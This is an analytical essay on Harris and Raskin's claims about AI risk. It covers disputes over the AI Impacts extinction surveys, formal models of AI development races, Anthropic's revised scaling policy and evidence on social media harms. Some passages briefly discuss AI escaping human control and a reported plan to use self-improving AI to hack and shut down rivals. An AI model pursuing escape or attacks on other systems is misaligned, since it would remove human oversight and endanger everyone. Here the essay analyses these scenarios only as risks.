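Harris and Raskin misreported the result in their talk by leaving out disempowerment. This made respondents who feared that humanity would survive but permanently lose its power appear to expect everyone to die. Harari and colleagues restored the missing words in the *New York Times* but introduced new errors. They wrote that over 700 people had been asked and that half of them saw this risk from "future A.I. systems", but only 162 had answered the question that produced this result, and it was specifically about failure to control AI. They also called the respondents top academics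 and researchers behind the leading AI companies, although AI Impacts had selected people for having a paper at one of two conferences, and Weiss-Blatt notes that some were students.

NBC's version was the most accurate. According to *Video Link*, a transcript of its interview with the pair, the presenter Lester Holt said that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome like human extinction. That fairly summarizes the question that 559 people answered, and it is almost as alarming as what Harris said.

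### The larger survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 2,778 responses in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Harris's figure is therefore at the top of the range, but still within it, even with a sample almost four times as large. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025. The paper also covers the 2022 survey, so Weiss-Blatt's complaint that no peer-reviewed journal had published that survey is out of date.

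In 2023, 68% of respondents thought AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Neither Harris's version nor the optimistic alternatives convey that someone can expect AI to go well and also think it might be a catastrophe.

The response rate was still only 15%, and some people declined for reasons related to the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it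 would happen. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. AI Impacts paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, which makes it unlikely that sceptics quit in disgust. Grace also says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder.

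Grace is less convincing about people like Dietterich. She mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents may have stayed away because of their opinions. She doubts the figure and says the effect would be small even if it were right. But for every 100 people contacted, 15 replied, and 10% of the 85 who didn't is more than half the number who did. If none of them would have put the risk as high as 10%, including them would lower a reported share of 50% to about 32%, which would still be a lot of worried researchers.

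Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone else, so activists can't have produced the result by flooding the survey. But the match also suggests that many respondents were guessing. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as those who study it, the answer probably owes little to expertise. A comment in *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that researchers will give a number when asked for one, but that it needn't be a belief they hold.

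The survey's other results give more reason for caution. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the forecasts gave the first a 50% chance of happening by 2047 and the second by 2116. If wording can move a date by 69 years, a 10% chance of extinction can't be a precise measurement either. The researchers also warn that experts in AI research are not experts in forecasting.

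People have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and Grace makes the modest claim that the surveys show this is wrong. She argues that this alone is a good reason to investigate the danger, and that it matters little for this purpose whether a third or half of researchers are worried.

A more recent British survey, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes thousands of written responses that the team sorted by hand. It concludes that researchers' concerns are far more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date may still mention misinformation first. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace wrote her replies.

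### Would you board the plane?

Harris's comparison with a plane that half its engineers distrust helps people feel what a 10% risk means when everyone's life is at stake. It also shows that a danger can be unacceptable without being likely, which is easy to miss in a debate about whether AI will kill everyone.

But an engineer estimating the risk of a crash can load a plane's wings until they break, run its engines for thousands of hours and check her estimate against the record of similar aircraft. The researchers were estimating the effects of systems that didn't exist, over an unlimited period. Giansiracusa (2023), an academic who criticised the *New York Times* essay in a Twitter thread, called the comparison "wildly misleading" for this reason. He argued that flight safety relies on well-understood physics and plenty of data, while the estimates about AI were just made-up numbers.

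Sundin compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet, which they might have imagined in 1903 but had no idea how to build. This is a good reason to distrust the 10%, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. If the Wright brothers had been selling tickets for the first jumbo jet, their inability to estimate the risk would have been alarming. Harris and Raskin's demand that companies show their products to be safe before release depends only on this uncertainty, so it would make sense even without the survey.

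The plane comparison also leaves out AI's potential benefits. Someone who refuses a dangerous flight can usually take another one, but a society that refuses advanced AI gives up whatever good it would have done. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave an average probability of 24% to an extremely good long-run outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. On the other hand, a passenger can choose not to fly, while nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that affects the whole species. Harris had this in mind when he accused the companies of loading humanity onto the plane.

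Giansiracusa also objected that AI experts benefit when people believe their technology is immensely powerful, while airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky. That incentive might explain what a chief executive says in public, but it explains anonymous survey answers less well. In 2023, respondents in universities and in industry both gave median estimates of at least 5%, according to AI Impacts.

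Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports on a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His estimate suits the comparison with engineers better than the disputed statistic does, because he works for a company that builds these systems and he gave a time limit. But it is still a personal judgement, not a failure rate from tests. Many people also suspected the motive that Giansiracusa had described, and took the post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public.

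### A number about a different danger

Even a perfect survey would have been odd evidence for this talk. The survey question was about future systems that people can't control, but Harris and Raskin had told their audience they weren't there to discuss that scenario. Most of the harms they described come from people using products that companies have already released, and a researcher could expect all of those harms while putting the chance of extinction at zero.

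The mismatch also affects what a listener should conclude. If there is a 10% chance that AI will escape human control and end civilisation, slowing public release is a weak response, and Harris's assurance that research could continue as fast as possible is hard to defend. But if the audience should ignore that possibility and concentrate on released products, the plane comparison doesn't belong in the argument.

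Harris and Raskin could reply that the two dangers are connected. Companies that release a chatbot before they know what it can do are unlikely to be more careful with a stronger system, and a developer that can't stop a chatbot from giving bad advice to a child already has a control problem. This argument is reasonable, but they would need to make it explicitly, because citing the survey figure isn't enough to establish it.

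Other survey results would have suited Harris's talk better, though some came after it. In the 2022 survey, 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, which would have supported his complaint that too few people worked on it. In the 2023 survey, more than half said that AI's potential to increase misinformation, strengthen authoritarian control or worsen inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Those risks were much closer to the subject of the talk than extinction was, though they would have made a less dramatic opening.

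### The charge of panic

Steven Levy, a technology journalist at *Wired*, saw an early presentation of the talk and responded in March 2023 with an article called "How to Start an AI Panic". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him as saying that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI, but that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse." The Daily Beast says he compared *The Social Dilemma* to *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film notorious for exaggerating the dangers of cannabis.

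Levy objects to the tone, and correcting the statistic wouldn't answer that. Harris and Raskin deliberately made their presentation frightening. They said they wanted to give the audience a more "visceral" sense of how fast AI was advancing, and warned that the feeling would wear off when people went home. Fear can make people pay attention to a neglected danger, but it can also make them worse at distinguishing a chatbot that gives bad advice from a machine that ends civilisation. Levy's objection has some merit because the talk moved quickly between the two.

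Weiss-Blatt was harsher and called Harris's work "Panic-as-a-Business". She recalled that in 2022 he had told *60 Minutes* that outraged and inflammatory language gets shared more, and argued that he was competing for attention by the methods he condemned. The charge is fair when applied to his use of the plane. On Twitter, Harris promoted the talk with a picture of a crashed aircraft and the claim that half of researchers saw a 10% chance that everyone dies.

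Some of her other accusations are weaker. She says the talk treats AI as an evil being, and cites its nickname for large language models, "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay creature of Jewish folklore. But when Harris explained the name, he said he didn't mean the models had minds or goals of their own. He was less careful later in the talk, when he told the audience that the models had "silently taught themselves" chemistry.

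The Daily Beast complained that the comparison with nuclear weapons left no room for discussing benefits. Raskin and Harris did discuss them, though briefly. Raskin began by describing his own project to translate animal communication with AI and a Spanish tutor he had made with ChatGPT in about 15 minutes, and Harris ended by predicting medical discoveries.

The article is more reliable when it reports an exchange between Harris and the journalist Kara Swisher. She objected that the extinction figure came from a single question with around 150 responses, in a survey that had not been peer-reviewed. "Don't trust one survey," he replied. The Daily Beast adds that he repeated the figure in the *New York Times* weeks later, but its chronology is unreliable. It places the talk a month after an open letter from March 2023, although Levy had reviewed the talk in March and the essay appeared on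 March 24. Whichever came first, the essay opened with a single survey, which Harris acknowledged to Swisher was weak support.

Weiss-Blatt and the Daily Beast also argued that Harris and Raskin had exaggerated the damage done by social media, so people should expect them to exaggerate about AI too. The Daily Beast cited examples from Harris's earlier work, including his claim in *The Social Dilemma* that nobody had raised similar alarms about the bicycle, which it called ahistorical. It then gave its own precedents, blaming excessive caution for holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops. These are as selective as Harris's examples, since they include only cases in which the alarm did more harm than the technology.

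A speaker's record is a reason to check his claims, but it can't show whether they are true. Giansiracusa checked the essay's claims sentence by sentence. He rejected the plane comparison, the claim of "godlike" powers and the prediction that humans might no longer run the 2028 presidential race. But he agreed with much of what the essay said about social media and called its conclusions about what to do "spot on".

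## What "race to recklessness" means and when rivalry makes developers careless

The case for slowing AI companies down depends on Harris and Raskin's claim that competition makes the companies careless, but not on the extinction survey. Harris made this claim on *NBC Nightly News* on 22 March 2023, in an interview that Hummel's *The Unregulated Dangers of A.I* (2023) covered two days later. He told Lester Holt that the launch of ChatGPT had been "like firing the starting gun", because other companies decided they would lose to Microsoft if they didn't release something too. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," he said, because they couldn't move that quickly "and also get it right."

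"Race to recklessness" means that companies release AI systems faster than they can make them safe because their rivals will. If a company is careless for some other reason, such as overconfidence, an agreement among rivals to slow down won't help much.

Harris has used the idea ever since, though not always in the same words. At the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, later in 2023, he warned that the race could end in tragedy, according to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*. At a Munich conference in 2025, he said companies were taking "many shortcuts" to roll out AI and called this "a race to recklessness" (interview in DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI*). In a TED talk that April, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (Harris, 2025), he spoke of a "race to rollout" in which shortcuts bring market share, which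 in turn brings investment.

In 2023 Harris used the phrase about chatbots that companies had released too early. By September 2026, when it appeared in the headline of Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026), the worry had shifted from releasing AI products to developing them at all. Fox interviewed Harris after an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger of AI that improves itself, and they discussed calls for the industry to hold back.

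### Four races under one name

Harris and Raskin often talk about several races as if they were one, though the races have different prizes and victims. In *The race no one can win*, a 2026 Masters of Scale interview, Raskin moves from the race to the bottom of the brain stem to the race to deploy AI, and then to a race to build AI that builds better AI.

| Race | Who competes | For what | Who bears the harm |
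|---|---|---|---|
| For attention | Social media platforms | Users' time, to sell to advertisers | Users and the society around them |
| For intimacy | Makers of chatbots and AI companions | The closest place in a user's life | Users, especially children, and their families |
| To release products | AI companies | Users, investment and training data | Users and victims of misuse, such as scams |
| To reach superintelligence first | AI companies and states | Lasting economic and military dominance | Potentially everyone, including the racers |

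The race to intimacy leaves less room for several winners than the race for attention, because people can divide an evening among five apps but most confide in only a few others. A chatbot that remembers a user's worries is also harder to leave, because a rival's chatbot would know nothing about them. The company could profit from the user's attachment through subscriptions or by steering purchases, even if the user spent only a few minutes a day with the chatbot. Recklessness here would mean adding flattery, or making a chatbot reluctant to end a conversation, before finding out how this affects lonely teenagers. When Harris listed some basic protections in his TED talk, he began with restricting AI companions for children.

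Raskin traces the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to the automation of coding. A company that automates coding can automate AI research, and its AI can then build better AI. That could give the company a runaway lead and the means to hack its rivals and shut their systems down. He says that people inside the companies imagine a cliff beyond which AI escapes human control, and that the weapons get bigger as the cliff gets closer. In his account, each company therefore plans to get there first, turn round, shoot the others and stop. CHT calls this the "Mission Impossible plan". Raskin names nobody who holds it, so it is hard to know how common the plan is.

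If the AI race really could end in catastrophe, AI executives have a selfish reason for caution that social media executives never had. A platform can harm teenagers and still make money, but a company that loses control of a superintelligence may be destroyed along with everyone else. Whether this self-interest is enough to make executives careful depends partly on how much they would mind losing to a rival.

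### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

Ten years before Harris's interview, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this problem into a small mathematical model. It makes the following assumptions:

- *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
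- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions always slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. What the losers build doesn't matter.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the teams' enmity. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

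Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so it expects to lose *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

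If every team instead knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. It gains by doing this only if *s* − *Δ* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as *Δ*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken, so a narrow lead is dangerous.

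The table shows the formulas' results when *μ* is 1, meaning that abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Probability of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
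| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column, the risk rises with enmity and with the number of teams. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

The effect of knowledge is more surprising, because teams that know nothing are the safest in every row. They settle on a moderate level of safety, while a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

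The model assumes that safety work slows a team down and that each team chooses once, without reacting to the others, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model is useful mainly for separating factors that the word "race" combines, above all the number of teams and how much they hate to lose.

### Two labs and a prize of 100

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why enmity matters so much. Two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth 100. A hasty lab beats a careful one 80% of the time, and two labs that work the same way each win half the time. As in the model above, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, which leaves both labs with 0. The chance of disaster is 2% if the winner worked carefully and 20% if it worked hastily.

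If losing is also worth 0, a hasty lab with a careful rival can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100, or 64. If it were careful too, it could expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100, or 49. The table shows the other results, along with those for a lab that values a rival's safe win at 80.

| Expected value to one lab | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is worth 0: careful | 49 | 19.6 |
| Losing is worth 0: hasty | 64 | 40 |
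| Rival's safe win is worth 80: careful | 88.2 | 70.8 |
| Rival's safe win is worth 80: hasty | 79.7 | 72 |

When losing is worth 0, each lab does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and end up with 40 each, when they could have had 49 each if neither hurried, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 20%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two platforms face when infinite scroll is expensive.

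A lab might value a rival's safe win at 80 if it expected to share in the cures and economic growth that followed. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, its enmity would be 0.2. The lab now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (88.2, against 79.7 for rushing), so two careful labs have no reason to speed up, even without a treaty. But it still does slightly better by rushing if its rival rushes (72, against 70.8 for being careful), so if both labs are rushing, neither will slow down alone.

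If a lab values a rival's safe win at less than about 51, it does best by rushing, whatever its rival does. Above about 85 it does best by being careful, and between those values it does best by copying its rival. Harris and Raskin's third rule of technology, that a race without coordination ends in tragedy, is therefore true only if losing is bad enough.

The remedy also depends on where the labs stand. Between 51 and 85, two hasty labs both gain by slowing down together and neither then wants to break the agreement, so they mainly need to trust each other. Below 51, each would gain by cheating, so someone has to enforce the rules.

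Harris described a similar switch in October 2026, when he told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" exceeds "the fear of me losing to you". In his TED talk he had argued that people race because they believe it is inevitable, and that a shared understanding of the danger would make coordination the rational choice. That argument works well in the middle range, where a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, but less well if losing is worth 0, because a lab that is certain its rival will be cautious can still gain by hurrying.

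Harris and Raskin describe executives who fear ending up under someone else's power, which suggests high enmity. Raskin told Masters of Scale that people in Silicon Valley also believe their own values are better than everyone else's. TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026) paraphrases Harris as hoping that public pressure could unite powerful men who hate losing to each other. If enmity is high, appeals to a shared interest may not be enough.

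Governments face a version of this problem too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that two states face a prisoner's dilemma in which each should race. It argues that racing brings its own risks, that states may overestimate what they would win, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The last point matters a great deal if the opponent is waiting to see what happens, but not if it will race anyway.

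Liability, which Harris recommends, also changes the numbers. Suppose losing is worth 0 and a lab must pay damages for any disaster it causes. The damages must exceed 100, the whole value of the prize, to make care the best reply to a careful rival, and about 212 to make it the best reply to a hasty one. A company that has bet everything on winning couldn't pay that much, so liability would probably work better for the ordinary harms of released products than for a catastrophe.

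### What rivals can see

Real companies watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model assumes that the firms care only about those profits, not about harm to the public.

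Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only outcome when danger is low, and that when danger is high the only outcome is "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels, either can happen. The two-lab example has the same pattern. If a rival's safe win is worth 80, haste is the only stable outcome when its chance of causing disaster is below about 9%, and care is the only stable outcome when that chance is above about 25%.

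This complicates the argument that competition to build or release AI is itself the main source of danger. Competition does the most damage here when the risk is too small to frighten the companies but large enough to matter to everyone else. Companies that underestimate a large risk will behave the same way. Warning them can therefore help even if nobody changes the rules, which is a point in favour of Harris and Raskin's campaign.

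Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about what happens when developers know more about their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses only once, so learning about a rival can tempt it to cut corners but can't help it respond later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and that prospect discourages both from speeding up. AI companies make such decisions repeatedly, so their result is probably the better guide.

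It also suggests a problem with Harris and Raskin's main request in 2023. Slowing releases while research continued at full speed would widen the gap between what a company has built and what its rivals can see, unless companies also disclosed their internal progress.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

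The main predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the most reliable predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

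Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a disaster that ruins everyone. The study does support the idea that one competitor's haste encourages another's, which keeps the two hasty labs from slowing down.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The best-documented real case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. The company dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* for the research organisation GovAI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as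 saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model for safety's sake in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when all its relevant competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic has yet to match them. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace or dramatically accelerate top research teams.

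That leaves out a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to. The policy closely resembles the middle range of the two-lab example, where a lab's best choice is to be careful only if the other lab is careful too.

This is better evidence than Harris had in 2023, because Anthropic itself gives rivalry as its reason, whereas Harris inferred from the timing that rivalry had made Snap release its chatbot. However, blaming competitors is also convenient for a company, and the change was less abrupt than it looks. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that earlier versions already had an escape clause. The second version let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led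 the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't later back out of.

Rivalry wasn't the only reason Anthropic weakened its promise. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Anthropic also acted on what it expected rivals to do, writing that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the rest carry on, "has not yet arisen".

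Employees at several companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who doubted that any lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

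These witnesses are well placed, but they describe the pressure without measuring how much safety work it has displaced. As a counterexample, Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after a security incident that July, so at least one company was able to stop for a while without waiting for its rivals.

### Safety as a competitive advantage

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says Anthropic set out to show that it could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top".

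The two-lab example shows that Harris's argument depends on safety being slow. If a hasty lab beat a careful one less than about 59% of the time, instead of 80%, each lab would do better to be careful whatever its rival did, even with losing worth 0. So careful labs wouldn't have to win more often than hasty ones, as long as caution slowed them only a little. Harris assumed that safety is slow when he told NBC that companies couldn't deploy so quickly and also get it right.

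Anthropic's record gives Amodei some support. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023, and say that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's current policy also commits it to making a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival has, if it can do so at a similar cost. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company has had two profitable quarters in a row and is outcompeting OpenAI.

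Karpf means this as criticism. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide how fast it should go. Anthropic's commercial success also doesn't show that customers were paying for safety, since they may have preferred its models for other reasons. Companies can copy weaker safety practices too, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

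Competition on safety is most likely to work when customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. A business has good reason to avoid a chatbot that leaks its data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a lower risk of loss of control, because it can't observe that risk and the harm would fall on everyone whichever model it bought. Amodei himself now thinks that investing in safety isn't enough, and argues in the same essay that companies must also improve their models more slowly.

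## Whether social media did the harm the argument assumes

Harris treats social media as the race whose outcome everyone can already see. In his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he called addiction, fake news, polarisation and teenage suicide "a direct consequence of a race to the bottom of the brain stem". He was claiming both that platforms designed their products to maximise engagement (the time, clicks and comments they get from users) and that this caused the harms. Lawsuits have produced plenty of evidence for the first claim, but researchers still disagree about much of the second.

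### What the platforms optimised for

Much of the evidence about design appears in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The judge cited an internal presentation from 2020 that described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens". A graphic in the presentation had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Witnesses described an internal report showing that by 2018 Meta knew autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like".

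The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta's recommendation algorithms maximise engagement for teenagers as well as adults. He said Meta could have optimised them for other goals, such as safety or what users say they value.

People can engage with posts they don't enjoy. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. The ranked feed showed more angry posts attacking the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. This weakens the defence that people spend longer with a product simply because it is better.

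Meta's own research suggests that a minority of teenagers struggle to control their use of Instagram. In 2022 the company estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours that would make most people lose sleep. Showing such behaviours is a looser standard than a diagnosis of addiction, but Meta had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

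The ruling also documents a more direct harm from Instagram, which recommended children's accounts to adults who had already shown an interest in children. In a 2019 internal document on inappropriate contact with children, Meta reported that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Harris warned the Senate about a similar pattern on YouTube the same year.

### Teenage mental health

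The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media transformed childhood in the early 2010s and caused a surge in anxiety and depression, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book for *Nature* in *The Great Rewiring* (2024) and wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt described but had found small effects, inconsistent effects or none. In her reading, studies that follow young people over time suggest that those who already have problems use social media more, or differently.

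The best-known correlational study supports Odgers. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents. Well-being and technology use can each be defined in many defensible ways, so they ran thousands of versions of the analysis. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being (a correlation of about 0.06), and its negative association with well-being was weaker than that of wearing glasses.

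Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this average included boys and harmless activities such as watching television. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which teenagers and activities to include. Neither figure shows whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use more social media.

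Experiments can separate the two. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that paying randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott and another team, reports a far larger experiment, with about 35,000 people. Those who left for six weeks before the 2020 election scored better on happiness, anxiety and depression than those who left for only one week. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect, as Haidt would expect.

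Other reviews are less favourable to Haidt. In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health*, Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had included very short experiments, in which heavy users might feel worse because they were in withdrawal.

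A rough calculation suggests these effects are far too small to explain an epidemic. Suppose symptoms of depression follow a bell curve and 10% of people are above the threshold for a diagnosis. If everyone's symptoms get worse by 0.06 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11%, which is a lot of extra cases in a large country. But doubling the share to 20% would take a shift of 0.44 standard deviations, about seven times as large.

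Haidt can reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing. They involved adults, lasted weeks and removed one person at a time, and a teenager who quits Instagram alone still has friends who organise their lives on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) gives this reply some support. On average, the students surveyed wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave together. The students evidently felt trapped, though this doesn't show that leaving together would have made them less depressed.

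The estimates from New Mexico's expert, Zachary Ward, were much larger than the experiments suggest. He analyzed a 2023 survey of students, adjusting for other factors it recorded, and reviewed medical research. He concluded that 26% of young people in the state with symptoms of depression wouldn't have had them without social media. The survey results could also reflect differences it didn't record, or depression that leads to heavier use.

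Even if Ward is right, social media explains only part of the rise in depression. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court noted that major depressive episodes among young people in the state had more than doubled in about a decade. If there were 50 cases before for every 100 now, and social media caused 26 of those 100, it could account for at most about half the increase. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure depression differently, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. Persistent sadness or hopelessness among the state's high-school students rose by only 16% over a similar period.

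### Political polarisation

Meta let outside academics design experiments on its users during the 2020 presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) gave some people chronological feeds. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) cut the content people saw from politically similar sources by about a third. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott et al., 2024) had some people deactivate their accounts.

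| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | None detected |
| Deactivation | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks, compared with one | None detected |

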